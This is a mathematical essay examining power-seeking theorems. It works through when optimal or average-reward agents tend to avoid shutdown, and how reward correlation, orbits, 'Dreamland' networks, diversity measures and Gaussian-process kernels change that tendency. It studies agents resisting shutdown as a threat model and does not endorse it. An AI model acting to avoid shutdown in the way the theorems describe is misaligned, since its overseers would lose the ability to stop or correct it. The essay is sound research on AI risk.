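When shutdown takes fewer steps to reach than the alternatives, it can be optimal for most orders of the rewards. Suppose there are two alternatives to shutdown, γ = 1/2, and the five states have the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order. Staying on has a value equal to the average of the intermediate reward and the better final reward. Because the gaps are so wide, the worse of these two rewards largely determines the average. Staying on is therefore optimal only if both are better than shutdown's reward,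 which happens in 50 of the 120 possible orders. Shutdown is optimal in the other 70. Adding more final states, with rewards spaced in the same way, brings the share of orders in which staying on is optimal closer to one half, but it never reaches one half. If shutdown also took an extra step to reach, the two routes would match and the proposition would apply at every discount rate.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by considering only agents that maximise average reward. It uses recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. For a policy that ends in an absorbing state, this is simply 1 for that state and 0 for all others. Let A and B be two sets of these long-run distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Suppose that B contains a copy of A, and that no state visited in A or B appears in any of the other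 long-run distributions worth considering (those that are strictly best for some reward function). Then

P_D(B, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P_D(A, average),

where "average" indicates that the agent maximises average reward. Again the reversed relation fails if B has something extra that is strictly best for some reward function.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent can stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state within reach, then

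P_D(anything but staying in x, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P_D(staying in x, average),

and if there are at least two others, the reversed relation fails. Let x be the shutdown state and this covers the shutdown choice for every reward distribution.

The paper points out that the corollary applies equally to shutdown and to a robot idling at one particular spot in the middle of a room. The difference is that a robot can pass through the middle of a room and carry on, whereas an agent that enters shutdown can't reach any other state afterwards, so an agent that wants to end up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown entirely.

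Randomness can also rule out exact copies. If the ghosts in Pac-Man moved at random, a surviving player could guarantee only a mixture of final screens, and the single certain screen that follows immediate death would have no exact counterpart among those mixtures. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness makes its conditions hard to satisfy and leaves "almost similar" sets to future work.

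### More copies, larger majorities

If B contains one copy of A, this guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* left open whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli show that they can. They define an n-fold version of "most", in which at least n times as many members of each orbit must favour B as favour A. They then prove that this holds whenever B contains n copies of A, provided that each swap leaves the other copies in place and maps the full menu onto itself.

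At least n/(n + 1) of every orbit then favours B or is indifferent. In the Pac-Man example, survival contains two copies of death (the cherry and the apple), which gives the two-thirds in the table. A third fruit would raise this to three-quarters. In the shutdown choice with m alternatives, the guaranteed share is m/(m + 1), which is 10/11 for the gridworld trap.

The new theorem's 10/11 matches the IID figure, but for a distribution that isn't exchangeable, it is a share of the distribution's rearrangements, not of the reward functions drawn from it. A rearrangement counts in favour of staying on whether it makes staying on optimal 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

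Turner and Tadepalli present their result as a proof of the earlier paper's conjecture. If one action opens up 500 times as many options as its rival, then within each orbit the reward functions that favour it outnumber those that favour the rival by at least 500 to one. The result gives the minimum size of the majority within an orbit when there are exact copies, but it doesn't show which reward functions in the orbit an agent is likely to have.

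The proof also doesn't require the agent to be optimal. In the Pac-Man table, an agent that seeks the worst ending also survives in four of the six rows. The same bound holds for agents that accept anything above a threshold, agents that choose at random with better outcomes more likely, and agents that follow any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, so it appears even in agents that would have no use for power.

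### What this implies for a distribution that is not IID

An example shows how much a distribution can differ from its orbit as a whole. An agent that maximises average reward has two actions. One leads to a choice between three absorbing states, and the other leads to a choice between two different ones. Under IID rewards, the best of the five states is among the three with probability 3/5.

Now suppose three of the five states are so alike that they share a single random reward, apart from tiny independent differences that break ties. The other two states have independent rewards from the same distribution. There are ten ways to choose the three similar states, and the ten resulting distributions form one orbit.

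In effect there are now three draws, one shared by the three similar states and one for each of the other two, and each is the highest with probability 1/3. When the shared draw is highest, the tiny differences determine which of the similar states is best, so each side's chance of winning is proportional to the number of similar states it has.

- If all three similar states lie in the larger set, that set has only the shared draw, while the smaller set has two independent ones. The larger set wins with probability 1/3.
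- If two of them lie in the larger set and one in the smaller, the larger set wins with its own independent draw (1/3) or with two-thirds of the cases in which the shared draw is highest (2/9), which makes 5/9.
- If one of them lies in the larger set and two in the smaller, the larger set has both independent draws (2/3) and a third of the shared cases (1/9), which makes 7/9.

| Similar states in the larger set | Number of arrangements | Probability that the larger set wins |
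|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/9 |

Nine of the ten arrangements favour the larger set, as the theorem leads you to expect. Averaged over all ten, its probability of winning is exactly 3/5, because choosing an arrangement at random makes the rewards exchangeable again. In the tenth arrangement, the larger set loses two times out of three. All five rewards have the same distribution, so no state is better than another on average, and the larger set loses only because the rewards of its three states are alike.

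The pairing argument still works here. If the larger set is states 1, 2 and 3 and the smaller set is states 4 and 5, swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 5 turns the arrangement in which 1, 2 and 3 are alike into the one in which 3, 4 and 5 are alike. The larger set's chance of being chosen rises from 1/3 to 7/9. The theorem is therefore correct about this distribution's orbit, but someone who believed that 1, 2 and 3 were the similar states would still be wrong to expect the agent to choose the larger set.

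That belief would often be reasonable, because options on the same side of a fork tend to have in common whatever the agent did to get there. The one exceptional arrangement out of ten may well be the one that describes the environment.

For any distribution D, the theorem implies that at least half of D's orbit favours the larger set or is indifferent. It also implies that if D favours the smaller set, a specific rearrangement of D favours the larger one at least as strongly. Neither result restricts D itself. For example, the theorem applies to a distribution that always gives shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0, even though this makes shutdown optimal with certainty.

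In the five-state example, the general guarantee is also weaker than necessary. Only one undisturbed copy of a pair fits inside a set of three, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees just half of the orbit. A direct count gives more, assuming that ties have probability zero. A distribution favours the smaller set only if the two rewards assigned to it include the highest more than half the time. Two pairs with no member in common can't both do that, so every two pairs that do must share a member. At most four of the ten possible pairs can meet this condition, so at least six in ten arrangements don't favour the smaller set, whatever the distribution.

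### When one swap changes nothing

There is one useful case in which the argument does apply to D itself. Suppose that φ embeds A in B and maps the full menu onto itself, as before, and that it also leaves D unchanged, so that φ·D = D. Then

P_D(A) = P_φ·D(φ·A) = P_D(φ·A) ≤ P_D(B).

The first step relabels the options and the rewards together, the second uses φ·D = D, and the last holds because B contains φ·A. The inequality is strict if some option in B outside φ·A is sometimes better than every option in φ·A and at least as good as all the others.

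*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* draws this conclusion for distributions that every permutation leaves unchanged, such as IID ones. The version above needs only one particular swap to leave the distribution unchanged. It follows from the same argument, though it doesn't seem to be a separate published theorem.

When A and B are the only options and ties have probability zero, a still weaker condition suffices. It is enough that the joint distribution of the rewards involved in A and its copy inside B stays the same when the two are swapped. A then beats its copy exactly half the time. As in Gallow's upper limit of one half for shutdown, A can't beat all of B more often than it beats this copy, so P_D(A) ≤ 1/2 regardless of any correlations involving the rest of B.

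Identical rooms, which the 2021 paper also uses as an example of a regular environment, easily meet these conditions. Suppose one room is behind a left-hand door and two are behind a right-hand door, and an average-reward agent can stay forever at any spot in any room. Nearby spots in the same room have similar rewards. Swapping the left room with one of the right rooms, spot by spot, keeps each room's pattern intact, whereas swapping individual spots at random would break it up. If every pair of rooms is related in the same way, for instance by being independent, swapping rooms leaves the reward distribution unchanged. The best spot is then in the left room with probability exactly 1/3, however many spots each room has and however smoothly rewards vary within it. If the two right rooms resemble each other more than they resemble the left one, the full symmetry fails, but the weaker condition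 can still hold and limit the left room's probability to at most 1/2.

For shutdown, however, the relevant swap usually changes the distribution. It exchanges the shutdown state with one of the outcomes in which the agent keeps running, and those outcomes typically have more in common with one another than with shutdown. Exchanging the burned-down house with a tidy kitchen changed the distribution for the same reason.

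How much this matters depends on how shutdown's reward differs from the others. Suppose the rewards are jointly normal with equal means and equal variances. Any two are then interchangeable as a pair, whatever the correlations, so the weaker condition holds and shutdown is optimal at most half the time. Similarity among the running outcomes can raise shutdown's chance of being optimal from 1/(m + 1) towards 1/2, but no further. If shutdown has a higher mean reward, for example because the designer rewards compliance, the pair is no longer interchangeable and that chance can approach 1.

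Turner and Tadepalli's definitions lead to the same distinction. They let you consider only some goals, as long as the swaps turn any of those goals that favour the smaller option set into others you are considering. If you keep only reward functions that treat similar states alike, exchanging whole rooms still meets this requirement, but exchanging shutdown with one running outcome usually doesn't, because the resulting reward function treats that outcome differently from its many near-copies.

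### Why count every rearrangement once?

"Most" here counts each member of an orbit equally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that this is a choice, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Its discussion section adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may find it hard to pick out the orbit members that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

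Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this gap prevents the theorem from being used as a prediction, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and each of seven other states at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though it would behave differently if its values were rearranged. He suggests that the theorem's defenders must mean that such an agent is lucky, because it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

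Thorstad replies using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. A harmful act is now the best one in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, up from one of two, yet he is hardly any more likely to have turned out a criminal. Thorstad thinks the same holds for a capable system with reasonable, if imperfect, training, because learning connects its values to what the outcomes are, and rearranging the numbers ignores that connection.

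The best reply in the literature is Turner and Tadepalli's account of training, which predates the objection. They treat the reward function as a setting that developers choose, and call a training process retargetable if changing the setting changes where the trained agent ends up. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores well, such as Go-Explore, can learn to fetch whichever item carries the most reward, and swapping the reward weights of two kinds of item can be enough to make it leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. If so, the rearranged rewards are more than a mathematical device, because they correspond to agents that developers could produce.

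This answers the objection that rearranged values have no connection to actual agents, but not the objection that they are unlikely. Developers don't pick settings by shuffling rewards, and Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from reward settings to an agent's internal goals as speculation. Thorstad is right that a majority of an orbit is not a probability. The burden-of-proof argument for the IID theorems also applies here. The count gives a designer reason to check which arrangement training will produce, but it doesn't show that the arrangement will be bad.

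His example depends on a further assumption, however. Suppose there is one acceptable outcome and n harmful ones, and training makes the acceptable outcome w times as likely to win as any particular harmful one. It then wins with probability w/(w + n). With w = 100, that is 97 per cent against three harmful outcomes, 50 per cent against a hundred and 1 per cent against ten thousand. The number of harmful outcomes therefore matters a great deal if training has to rule out each one separately.

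Thorstad, by contrast, rejects robbery, blackmail and murder for the same reason, which is that he cares about other people, so lengthening the list of crimes makes little difference. The values he assigns to harmful acts are strongly correlated. (His Dreamland case, which replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, also depends on whether an agent values similar states alike.) The same would be true of an AI system that had learned a general aversion to harm. If a system had instead learned a long list of separate prohibitions, the number of harmful outcomes missing from the list would matter much as the counting argument suggests.

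## When many states are nearly alike

If an agent values all the ways to keep running for roughly the same reason, having a hundred of them may give it little more reason to keep running than having one. When rewards are normally distributed, the difference can be calculated exactly by applying ordinary probability to the published definitions. No power-seeking paper seems to include this calculation.

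### A hundred alternatives that resemble one another

Let shutdown's reward R₀ be a standard normal draw, independent of the other rewards. Let the m alternatives have rewards Rᵢ = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ, as in the equal-correlation case, so any two alternatives have correlation r. This time shutdown's reward doesn't contain Z, so Z raises or lowers all the alternatives together relative to shutdown.

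An average-reward agent prefers shutdown when R₀ − √r · Z is greater than √(1 − r) · Eᵢ for every i. The left-hand side is normal with variance 1 + r, so it equals √(1 + r) · X for some standard normal X. Dividing by √(1 − r) and averaging over X gives

P(shutdown is optimal) = ∫ φ(x) · Φ(x · √((1 + r)/(1 − r)))^m dx.

At r = 0 the integral equals the familiar 1/(m + 1). As r approaches 1, the factor multiplying x grows without limit, so Φ(…)^m approaches 1 for every positive x and 0 for every negative x. The integral therefore approaches 1/2, as if the alternatives were a single independent draw.

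Between these extremes, it helps to ask how many independent options would give the same probability. Call this the effective number of options, n. Setting the probability of shutdown equal to 1/(n + 1) gives n = 1/P − 1, which is also the odds in favour of staying on. With m = 100:

| Correlation among the alternatives | Staying on is optimal | Effective number of options | Expected best reward (standard deviations) |
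|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 11.5 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 57% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| approaching 1 | 50% | approaching 1 | approaching 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 cuts the effective number of options by almost nine-tenths, yet it lowers the chance of staying on by only seven percentage points, because a hundred options are far more than an agent needs to make staying on likely. The loss matters more at higher correlations, where adding options also does little to make up for it. For large m, the effective number grows roughly as m raised to the power (1 − r)/(1 + r), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the cube root of m at r = 0.5 but only the nineteenth root at r = 0.9. At r = 0.9, going from a hundred options to a million raises the effective number from 2.5 to about 6.5.

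The effective number of independent options depends on what you want to know, so no single number can stand in for a hundred correlated options for every purpose. The last column of the table is the best reward the agent can expect if it stays on, which gives the intermediate state its POWER. At r = 0.5, this reward matches the expected best of about 16 independent options, not 11.5, and at r = 0.9 it matches that of slightly fewer than three.

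A bonus for shutting down also works better when the alternatives are alike. With a hundred independent alternatives, a bonus of one standard deviation lowers the chance that staying on is optimal from 99 to 92 per cent. When the alternatives' rewards are correlated at r = 0.9, the same bonus lowers it from 72 to 44 per cent.

### When shutdown resembles the alternatives too

Shutdown need not be independent of everything else. Suppose its reward has correlation s with that of each alternative, where s is between 0 and r. All m + 1 rewards then share a component of variance s, which cancels out when the agent compares them. What remains is the previous problem, with a smaller correlation among the alternatives:

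r′ = (r − s)/(1 − s).

If r = 0.9 and s = 0.8, then r′ = 0.5, and staying on is optimal 92 per cent of the time instead of 72. If s is also 0.9, then r′ = 0 and counting states gives the exact probability again because, as shown earlier, equal correlation between all states does not change any optimality probability.

The number of options a robot effectively gains by staying on therefore depends on how much more the running outcomes resemble one another than they resemble shutdown. If the robot's goal concerns the condition of a whole city, most of the city will be the same whether the robot is on or off. The rewards for all outcomes, including shutdown, are then highly correlated, and the robot's options may count almost as much as if their rewards were independent. If its goal instead depends mainly on whether it stays active, for better or worse, the rewards for the running outcomes rise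 and fall together while the reward for shutdown does not move with them, so the running outcomes count as very few options.

### The limit of one half

The 50 per cent in the last row of the table doesn't depend on the rewards being normally distributed. The earlier limit on shutdown applies whenever swapping shutdown's reward with that of one alternative leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Shutdown then beats that alternative at most half the time, so it can't beat all the alternatives more than half the time.

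Ties don't weaken this limit, because they only lower the chance that shutdown is strictly best. If some way of staying on always has the same reward as shutdown, as in Tarsney's example of an agent that does nothing, shutdown is never strictly best.

Correlation alone therefore can't make a single shutdown state optimal for most goals, but a difference in the shape of the reward distributions can, even if shutdown's average reward is no higher. Suppose shutdown always has a reward of 1, and the alternatives all have nearly the same reward, drawn once from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Shutdown is then optimal about 63 per cent of the time, because most exponential draws fall below their mean. The same can happen whenever continuing to run is usually slightly worse than shutdown but occasionally much better.

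The limit also applies only to a single shutdown state. If there are several, with different rewards, one or another of them may be the agent's best option more than half the time.

### When every goal is neutral about shutdown

A state in which nothing happens may be one that goals rarely love or hate. To model this, fix shutdown's reward at 0, the average of the others. It is then optimal only if every alternative falls below average, and

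P(shutdown is optimal) = ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z · √(r/(1 − r)))^m dz.

When the alternatives are independent, this is 1/2^m, the lower bound that Gallow proved. For m = 100, that is less than one in 10³⁰. At r = 0.5 it is exactly 1/(m + 1), or about one per cent. It rises to 20 per cent at r = 0.9 and approaches 1/2 as r approaches 1.

Whether shutdown has the highest reward depends only on the signs of the differences Rᵢ − R₀. When all the rewards are independent, any two of these differences have correlation 0.5, because both contain R₀. The differences have the same correlation when shutdown's reward is fixed and the alternatives' rewards have correlation 0.5, so shutdown is as likely to have the highest reward as in the IID case.

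A correlation of only 0.1 raises the probability from one in 10³⁰, the figure for independent alternatives, to about one in 50 million. Multiplying a hundred probabilities of one half is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and outcomes that follow from the same decision to stay on probably have something in common.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses nearly identical states to challenge the counting argument. He starts with an environment from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in which the agent can shut down or enter one of two small rooms. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

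If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about copies then applies, so entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every discount rate. If the original theorem implies that agents will resist shutdown, then by the same reasoning most agents should prefer to stay in Dreamland forever.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland and teaching them about it. Defenders can instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing a single shutdown state with a large network of states wouldn't change behaviour much, the fact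 that shutdown is a single state was never good evidence that agents would avoid it.

An earlier version of the argument, in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), goes further. He writes that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, "we will lose access to most of Turner and colleagues' results".

The dilemma is a problem for anyone who counts states without considering what they are. If rewards are IID and there are ten running outcomes and 990 ways of counting sheep, Dreamland would be optimal 99 per cent of the time. Few people would believe this about a goal they could name. Anyone who rejects this result needs a reason to trust the same method when most of the outcomes involve running.

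### Weighing options by how differently they can be valued

The obvious reason is that the outcomes an agent can bring about in the world may include forests, factories and ruins, while the states in Dreamland differ only in which sheep comes next. On this view, an option should count only to the extent that goals can value it differently from the others. The effective number counts options this way for normal rewards, so we can use Dreamland to test it.

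If the rewards of a hundred running outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and the alternative is a single independent shutdown state, staying on is optimal 92 per cent of the time and shutdown 8 per cent. If shutdown is replaced with 10,000 Dreamland states whose rewards have a correlation of 0.99 with one another and none with the running outcomes, Dreamland is optimal about 13.5 per cent of the time. It would be optimal about 99 per cent of the time if its 10,000 states were independent of one another. At a correlation of 0.99, Dreamland would need around 10⁷⁰ states to be optimal half the time.

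We can reject Dreamland without giving up every argument from numbers. An agent can treat a huge network of dull states almost like a single state and still have many effective options elsewhere. Thorstad is right that the number of states in the network isn't very informative on its own, but the variety of what the agent gives up by entering it may still be.

Weighing options also makes the result depend less on how the world is divided into states. If each goal gives all hundred shutdown spots on the factory floor nearly the same reward, listing the spots separately barely changes the robot's chance of shutting down. Splitting a state into exact copies doesn't change that chance at all.

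The reply is weaker on where the correlations come from. The figure of 92 per cent assumed a correlation of 0.5 among the running outcomes. At 0.9, shutdown would be optimal 28 per cent of the time and the same Dreamland would be optimal 38 per cent of the time. The theorems give no reason to prefer either value. Choosing between them requires a substantive assumption about which differences between outcomes an agent's goal is likely to track.

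Thorstad thinks that arguments for power-seeking need such assumptions, and he sees his paper as extending Gallow's similar conclusion. The reply concedes this point. The theorem was supposed to require no knowledge of the agent's goal, but it now requires knowing which states the agent values similarly. That is still much less than knowing the goal itself, since you may be confident that an agent will value two sheep-counting states alike without knowing whether it likes counting sheep.

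Designers can also count on a large Dreamland as a safety measure only if they already know something about what the agent values. To attract agents with many different goals, a Dreamland would have to contain states that differ greatly in value to those agents. A rich simulation might do this for an agent that cares only about its own inputs. For an agent that wants actual factories, a million simulated factories may be worth the same as none.

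### Measures of diversity

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives the person choosing. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible axioms and showed that the only ranking that satisfies all three compares sets by their number of options, a principle they called naive.

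If you add the same new option to two menus with equally many options, their counts stay equal, but they may no longer offer equal choice when some options are similar. Suppose one menu contains only a tidy kitchen and the other only a burned-down house, and you add a second tidy kitchen to each. The first menu now has two nearly identical options, while the second offers a real choice.

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, responded with a rule based on similarity. It sorts the options into as few groups as possible, such that all members of a group are similar to one another, and counts the groups. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, illustrate the rule with an example. A country has one centrist party and four right-wing parties with nearly the same platform. Adding a left-wing party raises the number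 of groups from two to three. If the four similar parties had been left-wing, the new party would have joined their group and the number would have stayed at two.

This count agrees with the effective number when the alternatives to shutdown fall into k groups of near-copies and the groups and shutdown are mutually independent. Only the best group matters, so if rewards are identically distributed, staying on is optimal with probability k/(k + 1), regardless of group size. The five-state example worked the same way, with copies on both sides of the fork. The two measures differ when similarity is a matter of degree. A hundred options with pairwise correlation 0.5 form either one group or a hundred, depending on whether 0.5 counts as similar, but their effective number is 11.5.

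*Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) examined several ways of making a ranking of freedom sensitive to finer distances between options, and each led to an impossibility result. One difficulty is that comparing options two at a time can miss what a whole menu offers. In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe construct two menus of four objects, with each object described by four yes-or-no properties. Any two objects on the same menu differ in exactly two properties. But all four properties vary on one menu, while on the other all four objects have the same value of one property.

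A simple reward distribution shows why this matters for agents. Suppose an agent wants one particular value of one property, with all eight combinations of property and value equally likely, and an object's reward is 1 if it has that value and 0 otherwise. Within each menu, any two objects' rewards are uncorrelated. Yet the more varied menu always contains something the agent wants, while the other does only seven times out of eight. Correlations fully determined the earlier results only because the rewards were jointly normal with known means and variances.

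*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) measures diversity using weights on attributes instead of pairwise distances. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has, so a shared attribute counts once. If a set already contains a whale, including a rhinoceros adds the weight of attributes specific to rhinoceroses but nothing for being a mammal.

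This measure is closely related to POWER. Suppose an agent cares about a single attribute, drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. An outcome has reward 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The best reward available from a menu is 1 exactly when some member has the attribute, so the expected best reward is the menu's diversity divided by the total weight of all attributes. Choosing the weights is then the same as choosing a reward distribution. Nehring and Puppe note that their framework can also be interpreted in terms of the value of options.

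Diversity theory therefore makes the assumption about similarity explicit, but doesn't supply it. Bossert and colleagues say that any comparison of diversity must start from a judgement of how alike the options are. For the uses they have in mind, they suggest basing it on objective standards or social norms instead of the views of the people who choose. That is reasonable for party platforms, but it can fail for an agent whose goal is unknown, because the agent's own valuation determines what it will do. For example, an agent that wants a prime number of sheep will care which of two Dreamland states it is in, even if everyone else agrees that the two are alike.

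## Smooth rewards drawn from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. If the points are states and the values are rewards, each draw is a complete reward function. Here the process only describes uncertainty about an agent's goal before any rewards are observed, whereas statisticians mostly use Gaussian processes to infer a function from a few observed values.

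So far, rewards have been either equally correlated across all states or nearly identical within groups of states. In a Gaussian process, the correlation between two states' rewards can fall gradually with the distance between them, so it matters where the options lie and how far the agent can travel. Probabilists have proved general theorems about the maximum of such a process. Nobody seems to have published an application of these theorems to POWER, so the applications and most of the numbers below come directly from the definitions.

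### Kernels and length scales

A Gaussian process needs a mean for each state and a kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. Let every mean be 0 and every variance 1, so that no state is better than another on average. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(d) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between two states and ℓ is the length scale. States much closer together than ℓ have almost the same reward, and states several length scales apart have almost independent rewards.

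If two rewards are normal with the same mean, the larger one exceeds that mean by D/√(2π) on average, where D is the standard deviation of their difference. For the squared-exponential kernel, D² = 2(1 − k(d)). This gives the expected gain from having a choice between two states instead of just one:

| Distance between the two options | Correlation | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
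| 0.5 length scales | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Independent rewards | 0 | 0.56 |

Adding a second option a short distance away gains about 0.4 standard deviations per length scale of distance. Two options a hundredth of a length scale apart are therefore worth only 0.004 standard deviations more than one, although each is the better option half the time.

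The distance need not be physical. For a goal about kitchens, it might be the difference in the number of dirty plates. The mathematics doesn't determine the distance or the length scale, just as it doesn't determine the correlations in the Dreamland example.

### POWER as an expected maximum

An agent usually chooses between courses of action that pass through many states, so we need the distance between two visit distributions. Let r be the list of all rewards, K the matrix of their covariances, and f and f′ two visit distributions available from a state s. The values of the two courses are f·r and f′·r. Both are weighted sums of jointly normal rewards, so they are jointly normal too. The squared distance between them is the variance of their difference:

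D² = (f − f′)ᵀ K (f − f′).

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines POWER at a state s as the average, over reward functions, of the maximum over f of ((1 − γ)/γ)(f − eₛ)·r. Here f gives a policy's expected discounted visits to each state starting from s, eₛ counts the initial visit to s, and r lists the states' rewards. The entries of f − eₛ sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives weights that sum to 1. POWER is therefore the expected maximum of several weighted averages of rewards. If the rewards are jointly normal, it is the expected maximum of a Gaussian process indexed by visit distributions instead of states.

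An example from the 2021 paper shows what the formula adds. An agent in state x can stay there or step to a neighbouring state y, but from y it must return at once. The best it can do with y is to visit it every other step. After normalisation, the two courses differ only in a weight of 1/(1 + γ), which one gives to x and the other to y. If the rewards of x and y have correlation r, then

POWER(x) = √((1 − r)/π)/(1 + γ).

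The option is worth less when the environment makes the denominator larger or similarity makes the numerator smaller. For a very patient agent, POWER is about 0.28 standard deviations if the rewards are independent and 0.18 if y is one length scale away.

The published definition requires bounded rewards so that the average exists. Normal rewards have no bound, but the average still exists when there are finitely many states, because a weighted average of rewards can't be larger in size than the most extreme reward. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* gives a standard bound on the expected size of that extreme, which is at most 3√(ln n) standard deviations for n normal variables, whatever their correlations.

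Results that use bounds on reward need a small change to cover normal rewards, which are unbounded. The 2021 paper proves that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For normal rewards, you can apply this to each reward function and average, which replaces c − b with the expected gap between the highest and lowest reward. Smoothness over a small environment narrows that gap, so neighbouring states have even more similar POWER.

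### Comparing one kernel with another

Slepian's lemma compares two mean-zero Gaussian processes when each option's variance is the same in both. According to *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017), the process with the larger distances D "has a stochastically larger maximum", meaning that its best option is more likely to exceed any given level.

Absorbing states with equal variances meet these conditions, so the lemma applies to the shutdown choice. Suppose shutdown's reward is independent of the others. Whatever its value, raising the correlations between the alternatives either lowers the chance that at least one of them beats it or leaves that chance unchanged. The same is therefore true of the chance that staying on is optimal. This extends the earlier calculation for equally correlated alternatives to any pattern of correlations.

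Visit distributions usually have unequal variances, because an agent that divides its time among many states collects an average of their rewards. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality allows unequal variances, but it compares only expected maxima. If no pair of options is farther apart under one kernel than under another, the expected maximum is no higher under the first. *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* (Chatterjee, 2008) gives a short proof that also covers options with different means, as when a designer favours some states in advance. It also bounds the difference between the two expected maxima.

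So a change of kernel that brings all the agent's courses of action closer together can't increase POWER. A longer length scale brings absorbing states closer together, but it doesn't always do this for courses that pass through many states, which is why smoothness can also make options more valuable.

A third result, Dudley's entropy bound, replaces the number of options with a count at every resolution. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius ε, measured by D, that together cover all the options. Then, for some universal constant C,

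expected maximum ≤ C ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs over all positive ε. Splitting one option into a thousand near-copies raises N(ε) only for very small ε, and so adds little to the integral. Sudakov's minoration, which *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes* (2025) describes as a converse to such upper bounds, gives a guarantee in the other direction. The expected maximum is at least a constant times ε√(ln N(ε)), whichever ε you choose. An agent with many options that really differ therefore has substantial POWER. Neither bound tells you much about a particular environment, since the constants are generous or, as *Bounds for expected maxima of Gaussian processes and their discrete approximations* (2015) remarks of such bounds in general, often not explicit at all.

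### Dividing a region more finely

Under IID rewards, POWER depends on the modeller's choice of states, just as optimality probability does. Suppose an agent can settle anywhere on a strip of floor. If the modeller divides the strip into 10 cells with independent normal rewards, the best cell's reward is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the modeller divides the same strip into 10,000 cells, that figure rises to 3.9, even though the floor and what the agent can do on it are unchanged.

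With smooth rewards, the value of adding cells to a strip of fixed length levels off. On a strip one length scale long, a choice between the two ends is worth 0.354 standard deviations. Adding the midpoint raises this to 0.370, and no number of further cells can raise it above 0.40. This limit holds because the best reward on the strip can't exceed the reward at one end by more than the sum of all the increases on the way to the other end. The slope of the reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 per length scale, so these increases add up to 0.40 on average.

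That bound is too loose for long strips, where much of the climbing only makes up for earlier descents. Counting upward crossings gives a tighter bound. The best reward exceeds a level u only if the reward at the start does or the curve climbs through u somewhere along the strip. By Rice's formula, the expected number of such climbs is exp(−u²/2)/(2π) per length scale, so the expected best reward on a strip ten length scales long is at most about 1.7. Slepian's lemma gives a lower bound of about 1.2, because six points spaced two length scales apart have pairwise correlations of at most 0.14, and their expected best reward is at least that of six rewards whose pairwise correlations all equal 0.14.

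| Evenly spaced options | Independent rewards | Strip of 1 length scale | Strip of 10 length scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | under 0.40 | between 1.2 and 1.7 |

The limit grows slowly with the size of the region, measured in length scales. Even for a strip a thousand length scales long, it is at most 3.5 standard deviations. Having a limit removes much of the arbitrariness that Filan pointed out with Pac-Man, because two modellers will get nearly the same POWER once their grids are fine enough, provided they use the same kernel.

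### How far the agent can get

A discounting agent cares mainly about what it can reach soon. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most v length scales per step. After t steps it is at most vt from where it began. Climbing 0.4 per length scale on either side, the best reward within that distance exceeds the reward at the start by at most 0.8vt on average. POWER gives the reward at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), and the average t under these weights is 1/(1 − γ). Hence, for every policy the agent might follow,

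POWER ≤ 0.8 · v/(1 − γ).

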